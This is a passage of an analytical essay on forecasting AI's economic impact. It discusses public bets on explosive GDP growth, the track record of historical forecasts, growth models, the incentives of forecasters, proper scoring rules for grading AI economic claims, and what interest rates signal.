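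Escrow would probably have prevented the bet, though. Ho would have had to set aside $200,000 until early 2034 to win $50,000. At a return of 4 percent a year above inflation, the same money would earn about $67,000 elsewhere, so Ho would do better investing it than holding it in escrow as cash, even if certain to win. Without escrow, all five can keep their stakes invested until the bet is settled. This makes it cheap to take part, but it also makes the bet weaker evidence of conviction than $300,000 in escrow would be.

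### What the bet leaves undecided

The bet has the same outcome whether growth is 4 percent or 12 percent. The table shows output per person over seven years along four possible paths.

| Path | Output per person after seven years (today = 1) | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent every year | 1.15 | Moll and Ho |
| 4 percent every year | 1.32 | Moll and Ho |
| 12 percent every year | 2.21 | Moll and Ho |
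| 2 percent for six years and 15 percent in one | 1.30 | MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen |

On the third path, Americans would be more than twice as rich by 2033, which almost no economist expects. Moll would collect $10,000 even though his article with Imas would have been badly wrong. On the fourth path, Moll would pay $40,000 even though people would end up slightly poorer than under steady 4 percent growth.

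The 15 percent threshold is also higher than most of the disputed forecasts. Growth in Amodei's range of 10 to 15 percent would usually fall short. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario reaches 15 percent total GDP growth in 2030, but that is closer to 14.5 percent per person, so even that scenario would leave the outcome in doubt for that year. The economist Gad Levanon expects growth of 3 to 4 percent a year through 2031 if there is no recession, according to EconoTimes. That would be a marked improvement on recent growth, but the bet would have the same outcome as if the economy had stagnated.

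A win for Moll would therefore be weak evidence about who understood AI's economic effects better. Suppose MacAskill's side puts the chance of a qualifying quarter at 30 percent and Moll's side at 5 percent, and an observer thinks the two views equally likely to be right. If no such quarter comes, the observer should raise the probability of Moll's view only from 50 to 58 percent. If one does come, the probability of MacAskill's view should rise to 86 percent. The productivity bet between Gordon and Brynjolfsson has a threshold close to both men's forecasts, so it provides more evidence about ordinary growth but none about explosive growth.

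Caplan's bet with Karnofsky uses the level of world output instead of a one-year growth rate. According to Caplan, one way Karnofsky can win the $5,000 is if world output quadruples by the end of 2044. That takes growth of about 7 percent a year over 20 years, so Karnofsky could win after a long, steady boom that never produced a 15 percent year.

### Barnett's bets with Sanders and Caplan

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, made two bets in 2023 on 30 percent growth in the world economy. Erdil and Besiroglu use the same threshold to define explosive growth. Caplan gives the terms of both bets in *Explosive Growth Bet*.

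| | August 2026 bet | Barnett and Ted Sanders | Barnett and Caplan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth means | US real GDP per capita at least 15% above its peak | World output, or world primary energy use, more than 30% above its peak | World output more than 30% above its peak |
| Deadline | End of 2033 | 1 January 2043 | 1 January 2043 |
| Stakes (for and against) | $60,000 and $240,000 | $1,000 and $4,000 | $500 and $2,000 |
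| Stakes rise with | Consumer prices | A fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index | The S&P 500 |
| Implied probability | 20% | 20% | 20% |

All three bets have four-to-one odds, although they cover very different events. Sanders gave Barnett a second way to win, through energy use, without asking for better odds. The ratio looks more like a convenient round number than a careful estimate. The world threshold is much harder to reach than the American one. The United States produces roughly a quarter of world output, so if the rest of the world grew 3 percent, the American economy would have to more than double in a single year for the world to reach its threshold.

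Sanders's case shows how far a bet's odds can be from the bettor's own estimate. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, published the same year, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) put the chance of AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less at under 1 percent. If the chance of 30 percent growth is also about 1 percent, Sanders can expect to gain about $950 on a bet that can win him at most $1,000, not counting any rise in share prices.

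Caplan had the stakes follow the S&P 500 because, if Barnett is right, "$2,000 nominal will be a trivial sum in 2043". This partly makes up for money losing value in a rich world. If shares were worth five times as much after a boom as without one, Barnett's real odds would be 20 to 1, and the break-even chance would fall to about 5 percent. If each dollar was also worth only a fifth as much to Barnett, the two effects would cancel, returning the break-even chance to 20 percent. Nobody knows whether they would cancel, because the gains from AI might go to companies outside the index.

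Caplan mostly cites obstacles outside the technology, especially politics. He asks how world output could "more than double in a year" when assembling building permits can take a decade. This overstates what Barnett must show, since he needs a rise of only 30 percent, but permit delays would be an obstacle to that much growth too. One reader replied that countries that refuse to loosen their rules might lose out to those that do. But that competition would have to happen within 20 years and in enough of the world to affect global output.

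Another weakness is that Caplan's terms don't say whose estimate of world output to use, and several institutions publish one. Barnett opened a question about the same event on the prediction market Manifold, *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%*, which accepts figures from several bodies, including the United Nations. The question's title gives a deadline of 2043, but its rules give 2040. If a boom came in 2041, Barnett would win the bet, but the question would not resolve to "yes" under a literal reading of its rules.

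Caplan opened his account of the bet by admitting that Barnett "seems likely to beat me on our current AI bet", an earlier one about whether an AI could pass Caplan's university exams in 2029. A Manifold page, *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, shows a market giving Caplan a 7 percent chance of winning it. The page is about a different bet, in which Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu took the cautious side on AI progress, and one of them explains there that their timelines were too long. So Caplan and Barnett both underestimated what AI would be able to do.

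Losing the exam bet doesn't require Caplan to change his mind about growth, because his argument would apply even to an AI that got top marks. Forecasters seem to agree that the two questions are separate. On Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* (2024), 43 people gave him an 85 percent chance of winning the growth bet.

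## What the cases have in common and how far they apply to AI

MacAskill and Moll may have to wait until 2034 to learn who won, but the deadlines for most of the older forecasts have passed. The latest was 13 November 2026. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to about two thousand years of population estimates and forecast that the human population would become infinite on that day. According to Yakovenko (2025), *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, they chose the exact day as a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday.

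| Forecaster | Claim | Horizon | Result | Main cause of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keynes, 1930 | Living standards four to eight times as high | 100 years | Almost eight times in the US, four to five in Britain | None so far |
| Keynes, 1930 | A fifteen-hour week | 100 years | About 35 hours in the US | People preferred more pay |
| Strauss, 1954 | Electricity too cheap to meter | One generation | Households pay about 17 cents per kilowatt-hour | Left out the cost of building plants |
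| Hubbert, 1956 | US oil output peaks between 1965 and 1970 | 9–14 years | Peaked in 1970, passed that peak in 2018 | Left out new drilling methods |
| Von Foerster, 1960 | Infinite population | 66 years | About 8 billion | Extended an accelerating curve |
| Kahn and Wiener, 1967 | 100 innovations "very likely" | 33 years | About 45 arrived | Too confident outside computing |
| The Paddocks, 1967, and Ehrlich, 1968 | Mass famine in the 1970s | 2–12 years | The world's death rate fell | Underestimated crop yields |
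| *The Limits to Growth*, 1972 | Industrial output per person peaks in 2015 | 43 years | Still rising in 2023 | Added technical progress only in single steps |
| Ehrlich's group, 1980 | Five metals get more expensive | 10 years | 36% cheaper | Bet near the top of a long price rise |
| Simon, 1996 | Timber gets cheaper | 5 years | Price stayed higher | Too little time to grow trees |
| Madjd-Sadjadi, 2000 | Oil falls to $25 | 10 years | About $65 | Picked a direction for a volatile price |
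| Kurzweil, 2001 | The US can grow faster than 3.5% a year | None given | A little over 2% | Expected faster computers to mean faster growth |
| Simmons, 2005 | Oil at $200 or more | 5 years | About $71 | Looked mainly at depletion |
| Grantham, 2012 | US growth of 0.9% a year | 18 years | 2.4% so far | Expected weak employment and costly resources to last |
| International Energy Agency, 2016 | Solar additions level off at 50 GW a year | From 2016 | More than 500 GW in 2025 | Extended gigawatts, not percentage growth |
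| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance of AI gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 3 years | It happened | Underestimated language models |

### Regularities and their exceptions

People who gave a date for a sharp break were usually wrong. The breaks that Strauss, the Paddocks, Ehrlich and Simmons expected did not come, though American oil output did stop growing about when Hubbert had forecast. Hardly anyone predicted the dates of the breaks that did happen in Indian wheat yields in the late 1960s, American productivity in 1973 and the mid-1990s, and American oil output after 2008. The record is good evidence that people are bad at predicting when breaks will happen, but much weaker evidence that breaks are rare.

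Extending the long-run trend worked well for metal prices and American income, but badly for oil after 2000 and for British income, which grew nearly twice as fast after 1930 as before. The length of the trend also matters, since the 25-year rise in metal prices that may have misled Ehrlich's group was not part of a longer rise.

Cautious official forecasts were least accurate for solar power, which was small and growing fast, and fairly accurate for total energy demand, which was large and changed slowly. AI's effect on GDP involves both kinds of quantity. *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue rose from a few hundred million dollars to $12 billion in 18 months. American GDP, by contrast, is more than $30 trillion and seldom strays far from its trend.

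A forecaster who watches only the total will be late to notice a small part that is growing fast. If AI has raised output by 0.1 percent so far and this gain doubles every year, it would add 0.8 percentage points to growth in the fourth year and 6.4 in the seventh. But the gain may not double seven times. In the 2022 tournament, more cautious forecasts for green hydrogen and carbon removal would have been more accurate.

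Whether a forecast proved right often depended on the measure used. Simon loses most ten-year reruns of the metals bet when metal prices are adjusted for consumer prices, but wins a narrow majority when they are adjusted for hourly pay. Keynes correctly predicted the growth in income but not the fall in working hours. The measure mattered much less when a forecast missed by a wide margin, as Simmons's and Grantham's did.

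### Who resembles Simon and who resembles Ehrlich

AI leaders share Simon's faith in ingenuity. Simon counted on population growth to supply more minds, and a company that can run millions of copies of an AI model offers something similar without waiting twenty years for children to grow up.

The economists' main argument has the same structure as Ehrlich's. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two camps to "weak links", another name for bottlenecks. It cites a paper by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which output is only about 4 percent higher by 2040. Human labour is the bottleneck in this theory, as metal ores were in Ehrlich's.

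In a 2023 debate with the economist Matt Clancy, Tamay Besiroglu answers this argument much as Simon answered Ehrlich (Clancy and Besiroglu, in *The Great Inflection?*). He argues that as AI makes other work cheap, investors will try to automate whatever still slows growth. Clancy replies that rising wages have given investors the same incentive for more than a century, and growth has not sped up.

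AI leaders also resemble Ehrlich in predicting a break from trend. Ehrlich understood exponential population growth and expected it to overwhelm the economy within years. He later said he had known too little economics. People who build AI may likewise understand the technology but misjudge its economic effects.

Sceptical economists predict slow growth rather than scarcity. AI Frontiers describes their forecasts as modest productivity gains and a future "barely different from today's". Even growth of 2.5 percent a year would make the American economy about 85 percent larger in 25 years. Like Simon, these economists expect a long trend to continue, and they would probably have taken his side in 1980.

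Simon's forecast in 1980 had a century of evidence behind it, since price spikes had repeatedly led to new mines and substitutes and the world had never run out of a metal. Economists' forecasts for the next ten years are closer to Simon's in this respect, because slow adoption and bottlenecks are well documented and no economy has yet replaced most of its workers with machines. But the obstacles to solar power were also well documented in 2010, and the International Energy Agency still underestimated solar's growth. AI leaders have also been more accurate than most forecasters about how fast AI would improve, whereas Ehrlich had no such record on famine.

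### Steady or accelerating growth as the base rate

A base rate is how often an event of the same kind has happened before, and the two camps take theirs from different periods. American GDP per person has grown about 1.7 percent a year since 1820 (Roodman 2020, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*) and about 2 percent a year over the last 150 years. Electricity, cars and computers did not change the rate for long. On this record, a lasting jump to 10 percent looks extremely unlikely.

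The other camp looks at total world output over millennia. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses estimates in which growth first passed 0.03 percent a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent in 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took more than 6,000 years and the second about 500. A third would bring growth to 30 percent a year.

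Roodman fitted a formula to such estimates, which leaves out random shocks here:

growth rate = *s* × (world output)^*B*

Here *s* is a constant, and Roodman's preferred estimate of *B* is 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent. Projected forward, the formula gives infinite output at a median date of 2047. Roodman does not expect this to happen, but he takes it as a sign that output may rise enormously or collapse, and that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest.

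Von Foerster's population forecast came from the same family of equations. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) gives the formula as 179 billion divided by (2026.87 − year)^0.99. For 1990 it yields 5.0 billion people, close to the actual 5.3 billion, but for 2020 it yields about 27 billion, when the actual number was 7.8 billion. The growth rate had been falling since around 1970, long before the total diverged from the formula. In Yakovenko's revised version, population peaks at about 8.2 billion in 2030, but the world has probably passed that number already, since its population grows by about 70 million a year.

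Roodman's formula has the same problem with recent data. World output is about eight times what it was in 1960, so the growth rate should have roughly tripled. Instead it fell from about 5 percent a year in the 1960s to about 3 percent.

Davidson explains why growth accelerated for millennia and then held steady for 150 years. For most of history, new ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Around 1880, people in richer countries began to have fewer children as incomes rose, which broke the loop. AI workers could restore it, because companies can turn extra output into more of them. On this account, both periods are good guides, each to a different kind of economy. Davidson put the chance of 30 percent growth by 2100 at more than 10 percent, based on a chance above 30 percent that people develop good enough AI and a chance above one in three that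 explosive growth follows if they do. Davidson also judged that economic data gave no sign of an explosion within about 20 years, which is well past the 2033 deadline in MacAskill's bet, but this was before the recent surge in AI abilities.

Critics have attacked the data, the arithmetic and the theory. Ben Garfinkel's 2020 essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* found very little support for steady acceleration before the Industrial Revolution. One influential set of estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE seems to come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel argues that a one-time jump around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as steady acceleration does. In a comment on the essay, Roodman agreed that accelerations may come in episodes and that all of them may be in the past. He added that this does not rule out another acceleration,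 and that giving his model even a little weight makes extreme outcomes much more likely.

Benjamin Jones, an economist who reviewed Davidson's report, objected to measuring acceleration by ratios. If early growth was 0.3 percent a year, the rise to 3 percent was tenfold. If it was 0.03 percent, the rise was a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite and could justify any forecast. In every case growth rose by about 3 percentage points, and nobody has seen a rise of 30. Davidson replied that an economist in 1600 could have dismissed 3 percent growth in the same way. That is a fair reply to someone who rules out 30 percent growth, but it gives no reason to expect such growth.

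Jones also pointed out that computing power per dollar had improved by more than 30 percent a year, but bottlenecks had kept this from speeding up economic growth. If the economy grew by 30 percent a year, income would be about 700 times as high after 25 years. Jones found a burst of such growth lasting perhaps a decade more plausible than a longer one.

Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation thinks the theory's models are poor guides to the distant future because they are so sensitive to their assumptions. In the simplest of them, growth eventually fades if doubling the machines and AI workers slightly less than doubles output, but accelerates towards infinity if it slightly more than doubles output. The same criticism applies to models of steady growth, because Davidson found that most theories produce a constant growth rate only if one number takes an exact value.

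Hammond also cites research by Thomas Philippon, who found that productivity tends to rise by constant amounts, not constant percentages. If productivity is 100 and gains 2 points a year, it grows 2 percent now but 1 percent once it reaches 200. Philippon found a single break in this trend in 130 years of American data, around 1930, after electricity had spread. Hammond expects AI to cause another break and a dramatic but temporary speed-up. He doesn't accept China's years of 10 percent growth as a precedent, because China was catching up from a much lower base.

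*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) offers a base rate between the two. In one of its scenarios, AI multiplies growth by about 2.3, similar to the effect of the three earlier industrial revolutions on growth in world GDP per person. Multiplying American growth of 2 percent by 2.3 gives 4.6 percent, close to Moll and Imas's figure of 4 to 5 percent. The 4.6 percent estimate is probably too high for the United States, where growth changed little when electricity and computers arrived.

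People who accept the long record can still get very different base rates from it. Suppose growth has accelerated markedly twice in 10,000 years, in the agricultural and industrial revolutions. At that rate per year, the chance of another acceleration in the next 23 years is about 0.5 percent. But world output also doubled roughly 15 times in that period, or once every seven or eight doublings for each acceleration. At 3 percent growth the next doubling takes 23 years, so the rate per doubling gives a chance of about 13 percent over the same 23 years. Two events are far too few to show which rate to use.

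For a deadline in the early 2030s, the steady record deserves much more weight, because it is recent and accurate and describes the kind of economy in which the growth would have to happen. Davidson also gave it more weight for the near future. For 2100, the answer depends mostly on whether AI comes to do nearly all work. Even if AI could do most or all human tasks, Besiroglu and Clancy disagree about the chance of growth at least ten times the usual rate for a decade or more. Besiroglu would put it at 65 percent and Clancy at 10 to 20 percent.

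### Incentives

AI leaders gain when investors expect fast growth, and large valuations and spending commitments give their companies a strong reason to want people to believe in a boom. Landymore (2026) reports in *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble* that Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion after selling shares to the public in November 2026. Musk promised SpaceX's investors $1 trillion of annual revenue before the end of the decade, Landymore adds, and SpaceX predicted potential AI sales of $26.5 trillion, equal to most of today's American GDP. Bernstein and Cummings doubt that Anthropic can justify a $2 trillion valuation, given how much it has committed to spend.

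Salesmanship alone doesn't explain everything AI leaders say. *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Altman called a stock market listing for OpenAI "ill-advised" and AI leaders were calling for a slowdown. These warnings are ambiguous evidence, because calling a product dangerous can also advertise how powerful it is. The leaders' beliefs may also have come before their financial interest, since people who expect AI to transform the economy are more likely to found AI companies. Working in the industry doesn't by itself produce high growth forecasts either, since the forecasts of AI company employees in Karger's survey matched those of the economists.

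Economists have weaker financial reasons to forecast slow growth, but they have professional ones. Wrongly forecasting 15 percent growth would embarrass an economist more than wrongly forecasting 2.5 percent, because most colleagues would have made the second mistake too. Some economists also work with AI companies. OpenAI brings university economists onto its research team part-time, and Korinek and colleagues wrote their scenarios for Anthropic's institute.

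Tom Cunningham, who compiled one of the main lists of AI growth estimates, left OpenAI in September 2025. He wrote in a farewell message that its economics team faced a tension between research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. OpenAI says it has only expanded the team's scope, according to a Wired article quoted in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. Anonymous sources in that article said OpenAI had become hesitant to publish research on AI's economic harms. If they are right, what the company leaves out about jobs is a bigger concern for readers than inflated growth figures.

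### What famous contests leave out

Famous contests are a biased sample of forecasts. People remember losers who made extravagant predictions, and publishers with a stake in the argument keep retelling the story. Shortly after Ehrlich died, Human Progress' *The Most Important Check in Economics* presented the 1990 cheque as part of the reason predictions of scarcity "keep getting it wrong". Yet Simon won only 54 percent of Human Progress's own ten-year reruns of the bet. Far fewer people have heard of the 2000 bet in which the optimist lost on oil.

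Bets also need a number that both sides trust and a deadline they expect to live to see. So they tend to be about commodity prices over ten years or less, and to leave out slow changes and things without a price. The table reduces this problem by including books and official projections as well as bets, but I didn't choose any of them at random.

The sample's largest gap is that every forecast in the table dates from 1930 or later. Growth in the richest countries was fairly steady in that period, so it was easy to be right by expecting the trend to continue. Malthus had a harder task in 1798, because the average person's standard of living had changed little for thousands of years, and he gave good reasons why population would keep absorbing any gain in food. But the Industrial Revolution was already under way in Britain, and the world now has about eight times as many people, who are on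 average more than ten times as rich.

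## How to score an AI economic claim

Anyone can avoid the bias of famous contests by collecting claims as people make them and scoring them all by the same rules. Most of the work comes before anyone knows the outcome. For each claim, a scorer should:

1. Copy the exact words, with the speaker and the date.
2. Separate the part about what AI will be able to do from the part about the economy.
3. Note any condition, and decide who will judge whether it held.
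4. Fix a quantity, a date and a data source.
5. Ask the forecaster for a probability or a range.
6. Choose a trend baseline and score that too.

### Two claims taken through the steps

Jack Clark of Anthropic made one of the claims below in October 2026, and Daron Acemoglu published the other in April 2024.

| Step | Clark | Acemoglu |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A $44 trillion US economy by 2030 "sounds very outlandish" but follows if AI keeps improving | AI will raise total factor productivity (TFP) by at most 0.71 percent in total over ten years |
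| Part about AI | AI keeps improving | AI can help with 20 percent of work tasks |
| Part about the economy | Output reaches $44 trillion | Companies profitably automate 23 percent of those tasks and save 27 percent of the labour cost |
| Condition | The part about AI | None |
| Quantity and date | Real GDP in 2030, at 2025 prices | TFP growth, 2024 to 2034 |
| Data source | Bureau of Economic Analysis, third estimate | Bureau of Labor Statistics, annual series |
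| Probability or range | None | An upper limit, with no probability |
| Trend baseline | About $34 trillion | 0.6 to 1.0 percent a year |

Paraphrases can change the size of a claim. An AI Frontiers article compares Acemoglu's 0.71 percent with a scenario by Anton Korinek in which the economy grows 18 percent a year, and calls the difference 25-fold. But 0.71 percent is a ten-year total and 18 percent is a yearly rate, so the difference is more than 200-fold. The article also drops the words "at most" from Acemoglu's claim, so if AI adds only 0.1 percent, a reader could score his forecast as wrong even though the result is within his limit.

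Clark's figure is in 2025 prices. If prices rise 3 percent a year and someone compares the figure with GDP in 2030 dollars, inflation will account for roughly a third of the required growth.

The condition needs the most care. Clark's condition already holds in a weak sense, because AI has kept improving every few months. The scenario behind the $44 trillion figure assumes much more, with AI doing nearly a third of all tasks by 2030. If that is the condition, it includes most of the economic claim, and the $44 trillion follows almost by arithmetic.

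A better condition would cover only what AI can do. The three descriptions of AI in Karger and colleagues' survey do that, and participants predicted which one a panel of experts would judge closest to reality in 2030. Clark's claim could read: "If the panel chooses the rapid description, real US GDP in 2030 will be at least $40 trillion at 2025 prices." That threshold is about halfway between the middle and extreme scenarios from Anthropic's economists, and it requires growth of about 5.6 percent a year from 2025. Under the same condition, the median economist in the survey expected 3.3 percent a year to 2030, with an 80 percent range of 1.2 to 5.5 percent. If the condition holds, the outcome should therefore show whether Clark's forecast was more accurate than those of most economists.

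Acemoglu's claim is hard to score because, although it gives a clear number, nobody can observe how much of TFP growth came from AI. The claimed effect is 0.07 percent a year, while estimates of baseline growth could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.0 percent, a range almost six times as large as the effect. The official TFP series therefore can't confirm the claim. Average TFP growth of 2 percent a year until 2034 could count against it, though something other than AI might have caused that growth.

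The inputs are easier to check. Acemoglu's figures imply that companies will use AI profitably on 4.6 percent of all tasks by 2034. If good surveys found in 2030 that companies were using it on 10 percent and saving the 27 percent that Acemoglu assumed, AI would have added about 1.5 percent to productivity, exceeding the limit four years before the forecast period ends. That would count against the claim even though the estimate of exposed tasks dates from 2023 and was based on AI of roughly that ability. The claim covered ten years and was not conditional on AI staying at that level, and a scorer should not add that condition afterwards.

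Neither claim comes with a probability. The simplest way to get one would be to ask Clark to divide 100 points among Anthropic's three scenarios. Acemoglu could name the gain that AI has a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. If a forecaster declines, the scorer should record the claim as unscored, because any probability the scorer supplied would be the scorer's own forecast.

### Scoring a probability

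A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. In the three rules below, lower is better.

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to what happened)

Continuous ranked probability score = ∫ (F(*x*) − 1{*x* ≥ *y*})² d*x*

In the Brier score, *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score uses only the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, and "ln" is the natural logarithm. The third rule is for forecasts that cover a range of values, such as growth rates. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and the site Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, according to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*.

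The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed his rule in 1950 because he wanted one that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. Suppose Ben privately thinks there is a 20 percent chance of 15 percent growth by 2033, and reports *p*. Ben's expected Brier score is

0.2 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.8 × *p*² = (*p* − 0.2)² + 0.16

The first term on the right is zero only when Ben reports 20 percent, so any other answer makes the expected score worse. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper, and all three rules above have it. Some natural-looking rules don't, such as the plain gap between forecast and outcome, an example given in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021). Under that rule Ben's expected score is 0.2 + 0.6*p*, which is lowest at zero, so he would do best to say that a boom is impossible. Counting forecasts as right or wrong is also a poor rule. As *Evaluating Probabilistic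 Classifiers* (2023) explains, this rule does not distinguish between forecasts on the same side of its cut-off, so with a cut-off of 50 percent Ben would do as well with 2 percent as with 49.

Now add two more invented forecasters. Ada gives 15 percent growth by 2033 a 50 percent chance, and Cara gives it 2 percent.

| Forecaster | Chance given | Brier, no boom | Brier, boom | Logarithmic, no boom | Logarithmic, boom |
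|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Ben | 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| Cara | 2% | 0.0004 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 3.91 |

Ben's 20 percent forecast never gets the best score, even if it was the most reasonable estimate. Cara wins if there is no boom, and Ada wins if there is one. Proper scoring rules reward honest forecasts when people care about their own average score. But if only the winner gets a prize or a reputation, Ben does better by copying Cara's or Ada's forecast.

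A single outcome is also weak evidence of who was right. If the true chance is 20 percent, as Ben says, Cara will still beat him four times out of five. The absence of a boom is 1.2 times as likely on Cara's view as on Ben's (0.98 divided by 0.80), so someone who trusted them equally should end up only 55 percent confident in Cara. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 in her favour would take about 15 unrelated questions like this one, all ending in "no". A boom would be much stronger evidence because it is ten times as likely on Ben's view as on Cara's.

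The choice of scoring rule can also decide who wins. Suppose Ben and Cara answer ten such questions, Ben always saying 20 percent and Cara 2 percent, and one of the ten events happens. Cara narrowly wins on the Brier score, averaging 0.096 to Ben's 0.100. But the logarithmic score favors Ben, with 0.36 to Cara's 0.41, because it heavily penalizes Cara for nearly ruling out something that happened. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so the scorer should pick the rule first. The logarithmic score suits questions about rare, important events, where the difference between 2 percent and 0.02 percent matters, but it gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who says 0 percent and is wrong.

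For a yes-or-no event, the natural baseline is the base rate. No quarter since 1947 would have met the 15 percent threshold in the 2026 bet, so the base rate is 0 percent, which would be reckless to use given that penalty. A common fix, from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, is to add one success and one failure to the record. Ten periods of seven and a half years without a boom then give a baseline of 1 in 12, or about 8 percent.

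### Scoring a range of growth rates

In the third rule, F(*x*) is the probability that the forecaster gave to a result of *x* or less, *y* is the actual result, and the term 1{*x* ≥ *y*} is 1 when *x* is at least *y* and 0 otherwise. The rule takes the Brier score for the question "Will growth be *x* or less?" at every possible *x* and adds them all up. Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2017), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, give an equivalent form that is easier to compute, and they demonstrate their software on a model of US GDP growth:

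score = average distance from forecast to outcome − ½ × average distance between two random draws from the forecast

Suppose a cautious forecaster gives equal chances to growth of 1, 2.5 and 4 percent a year, and growth turns out to be 4 percent. The distances to the outcome are 3, 1.5 and 0, which average 1.5. Two random draws from the forecast are 1.33 apart on average, and half of that is 0.67. The score is 1.5 − 0.67 = 0.83 percentage points. By the same method, a bold forecaster who gives equal chances to 2, 6 and 10 percent scores 1.56. For a single number, such as a trend baseline of 2.4 percent, the score is the size of the miss.

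| Forecast | Growth of 2.5% | Growth of 4% | Growth of 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend baseline (2.4%) | 0.10 | 1.60 | 3.60 |
| Cautious (1, 2.5 or 4%) | 0.33 | 0.83 | 2.83 |
| Bold (2, 6 or 10%) | 2.06 | 1.56 | 0.89 |

If growth is 6 percent, the bold forecaster easily beats the trend baseline, while someone who predicted exactly 10 percent narrowly loses to it. If growth is 2.5 percent, the bold forecaster's score suffers because they gave so much weight to a boom.

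A score means little by itself, and Jordan and colleagues stress that these scoring rules are for comparing forecasts. A Brier score of 0.04 is excellent on a hard question but poor on one whose answer is nearly certain, such as whether the sun will rise.

### Updating before the deadline

We can update a forecast for 2033 as early signs appear. A 20 percent chance of fast growth is the same as odds of 1 to 4. Suppose we see a sign that is three times as likely to appear if fast growth is coming as if it isn't. That factor of three is the likelihood ratio, and multiplying the odds by it gives 3 to 4, or about 43 percent.

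If the same sign fails to appear, the estimate must fall. Suppose the sign has a 60 percent chance of appearing by 2029 if fast growth is coming and a 20 percent chance otherwise. If it doesn't appear by then, the likelihood ratio is 40 to 80, or one half, and the estimate falls from 20 to 11 percent. Writing down both probabilities in advance stops people from counting a sign when it appears and ignoring its absence when it doesn't.

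Two mistakes are easy to make. The first is multiplying the ratios of signs that have the same cause. Two separate signs, each with a ratio of three, would raise the chance from 20 to 69 percent, but spending on data centres and sales of AI chips are largely one sign, since companies buy the chips to put in the data centres. The second is counting news that people already expected. Analysts expected US productivity to grow at an annual rate of 2.8 percent in the third quarter of 2026, and it grew at 3.6 percent, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026). Someone who shared that expectation should react only to the extra 0.8 points.

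GDP itself is a poor early sign, since the paths that lead to a boom and to ordinary growth look alike until late.

### Long-term interest rates

Real interest rates, which are rates after inflation, might reveal what investors expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, start from a standard formula:

*r* = *ρ* + *g*/*σ*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *g* is expected growth in consumption per person, *ρ* is how much people prefer spending now to spending later, and *σ* is how willing they are to shift spending between years. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which raises rates. If *ρ* is 1 percent and *σ* is 1, growth of 1 percent gives a real rate of 2 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent. Expecting human extinction would also raise rates, because people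 would have less reason to save for the future.

In tests using inflation-linked bonds and surveys of forecasters covering 89 countries, real rates were higher where forecasters expected faster growth, and high rates tended to come before fast growth. *AGI and the EMH* pointed out that 30- to 50-year real rates were low, so either investors thought transformative AI was unlikely to come soon or the market was badly wrong. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin discussed why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were still not showing up in interest rates.

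The size of the signal to expect in bond prices depends on how long the boom lasts. A 20 percent chance of a single year of 15 percent growth, where 2 percent would be normal, adds 2.6 points of expected growth in total (20 percent of 13), or less than 0.1 points a year over the life of a 30-year bond. Bond prices are therefore almost no help in judging the event in the 2026 bet. A 20 percent chance of a decade of 12 percent growth would add about 0.7 points a year, which investors could notice.

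Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, report that many estimates of the long-run real interest rate in the United States are roughly one percentage point higher than in 2020. To see whether AI was the cause, they added up the changes in four such estimates during the three-day windows around AI news. The estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in those windows. News about government budgets explained about a fifth of the overall rise, and the rest is unexplained.

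In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) used a different method and found an effect in the same direction. They tracked bond yields around 30 major model releases from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for roughly six weeks. Yields fell mostly around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner.

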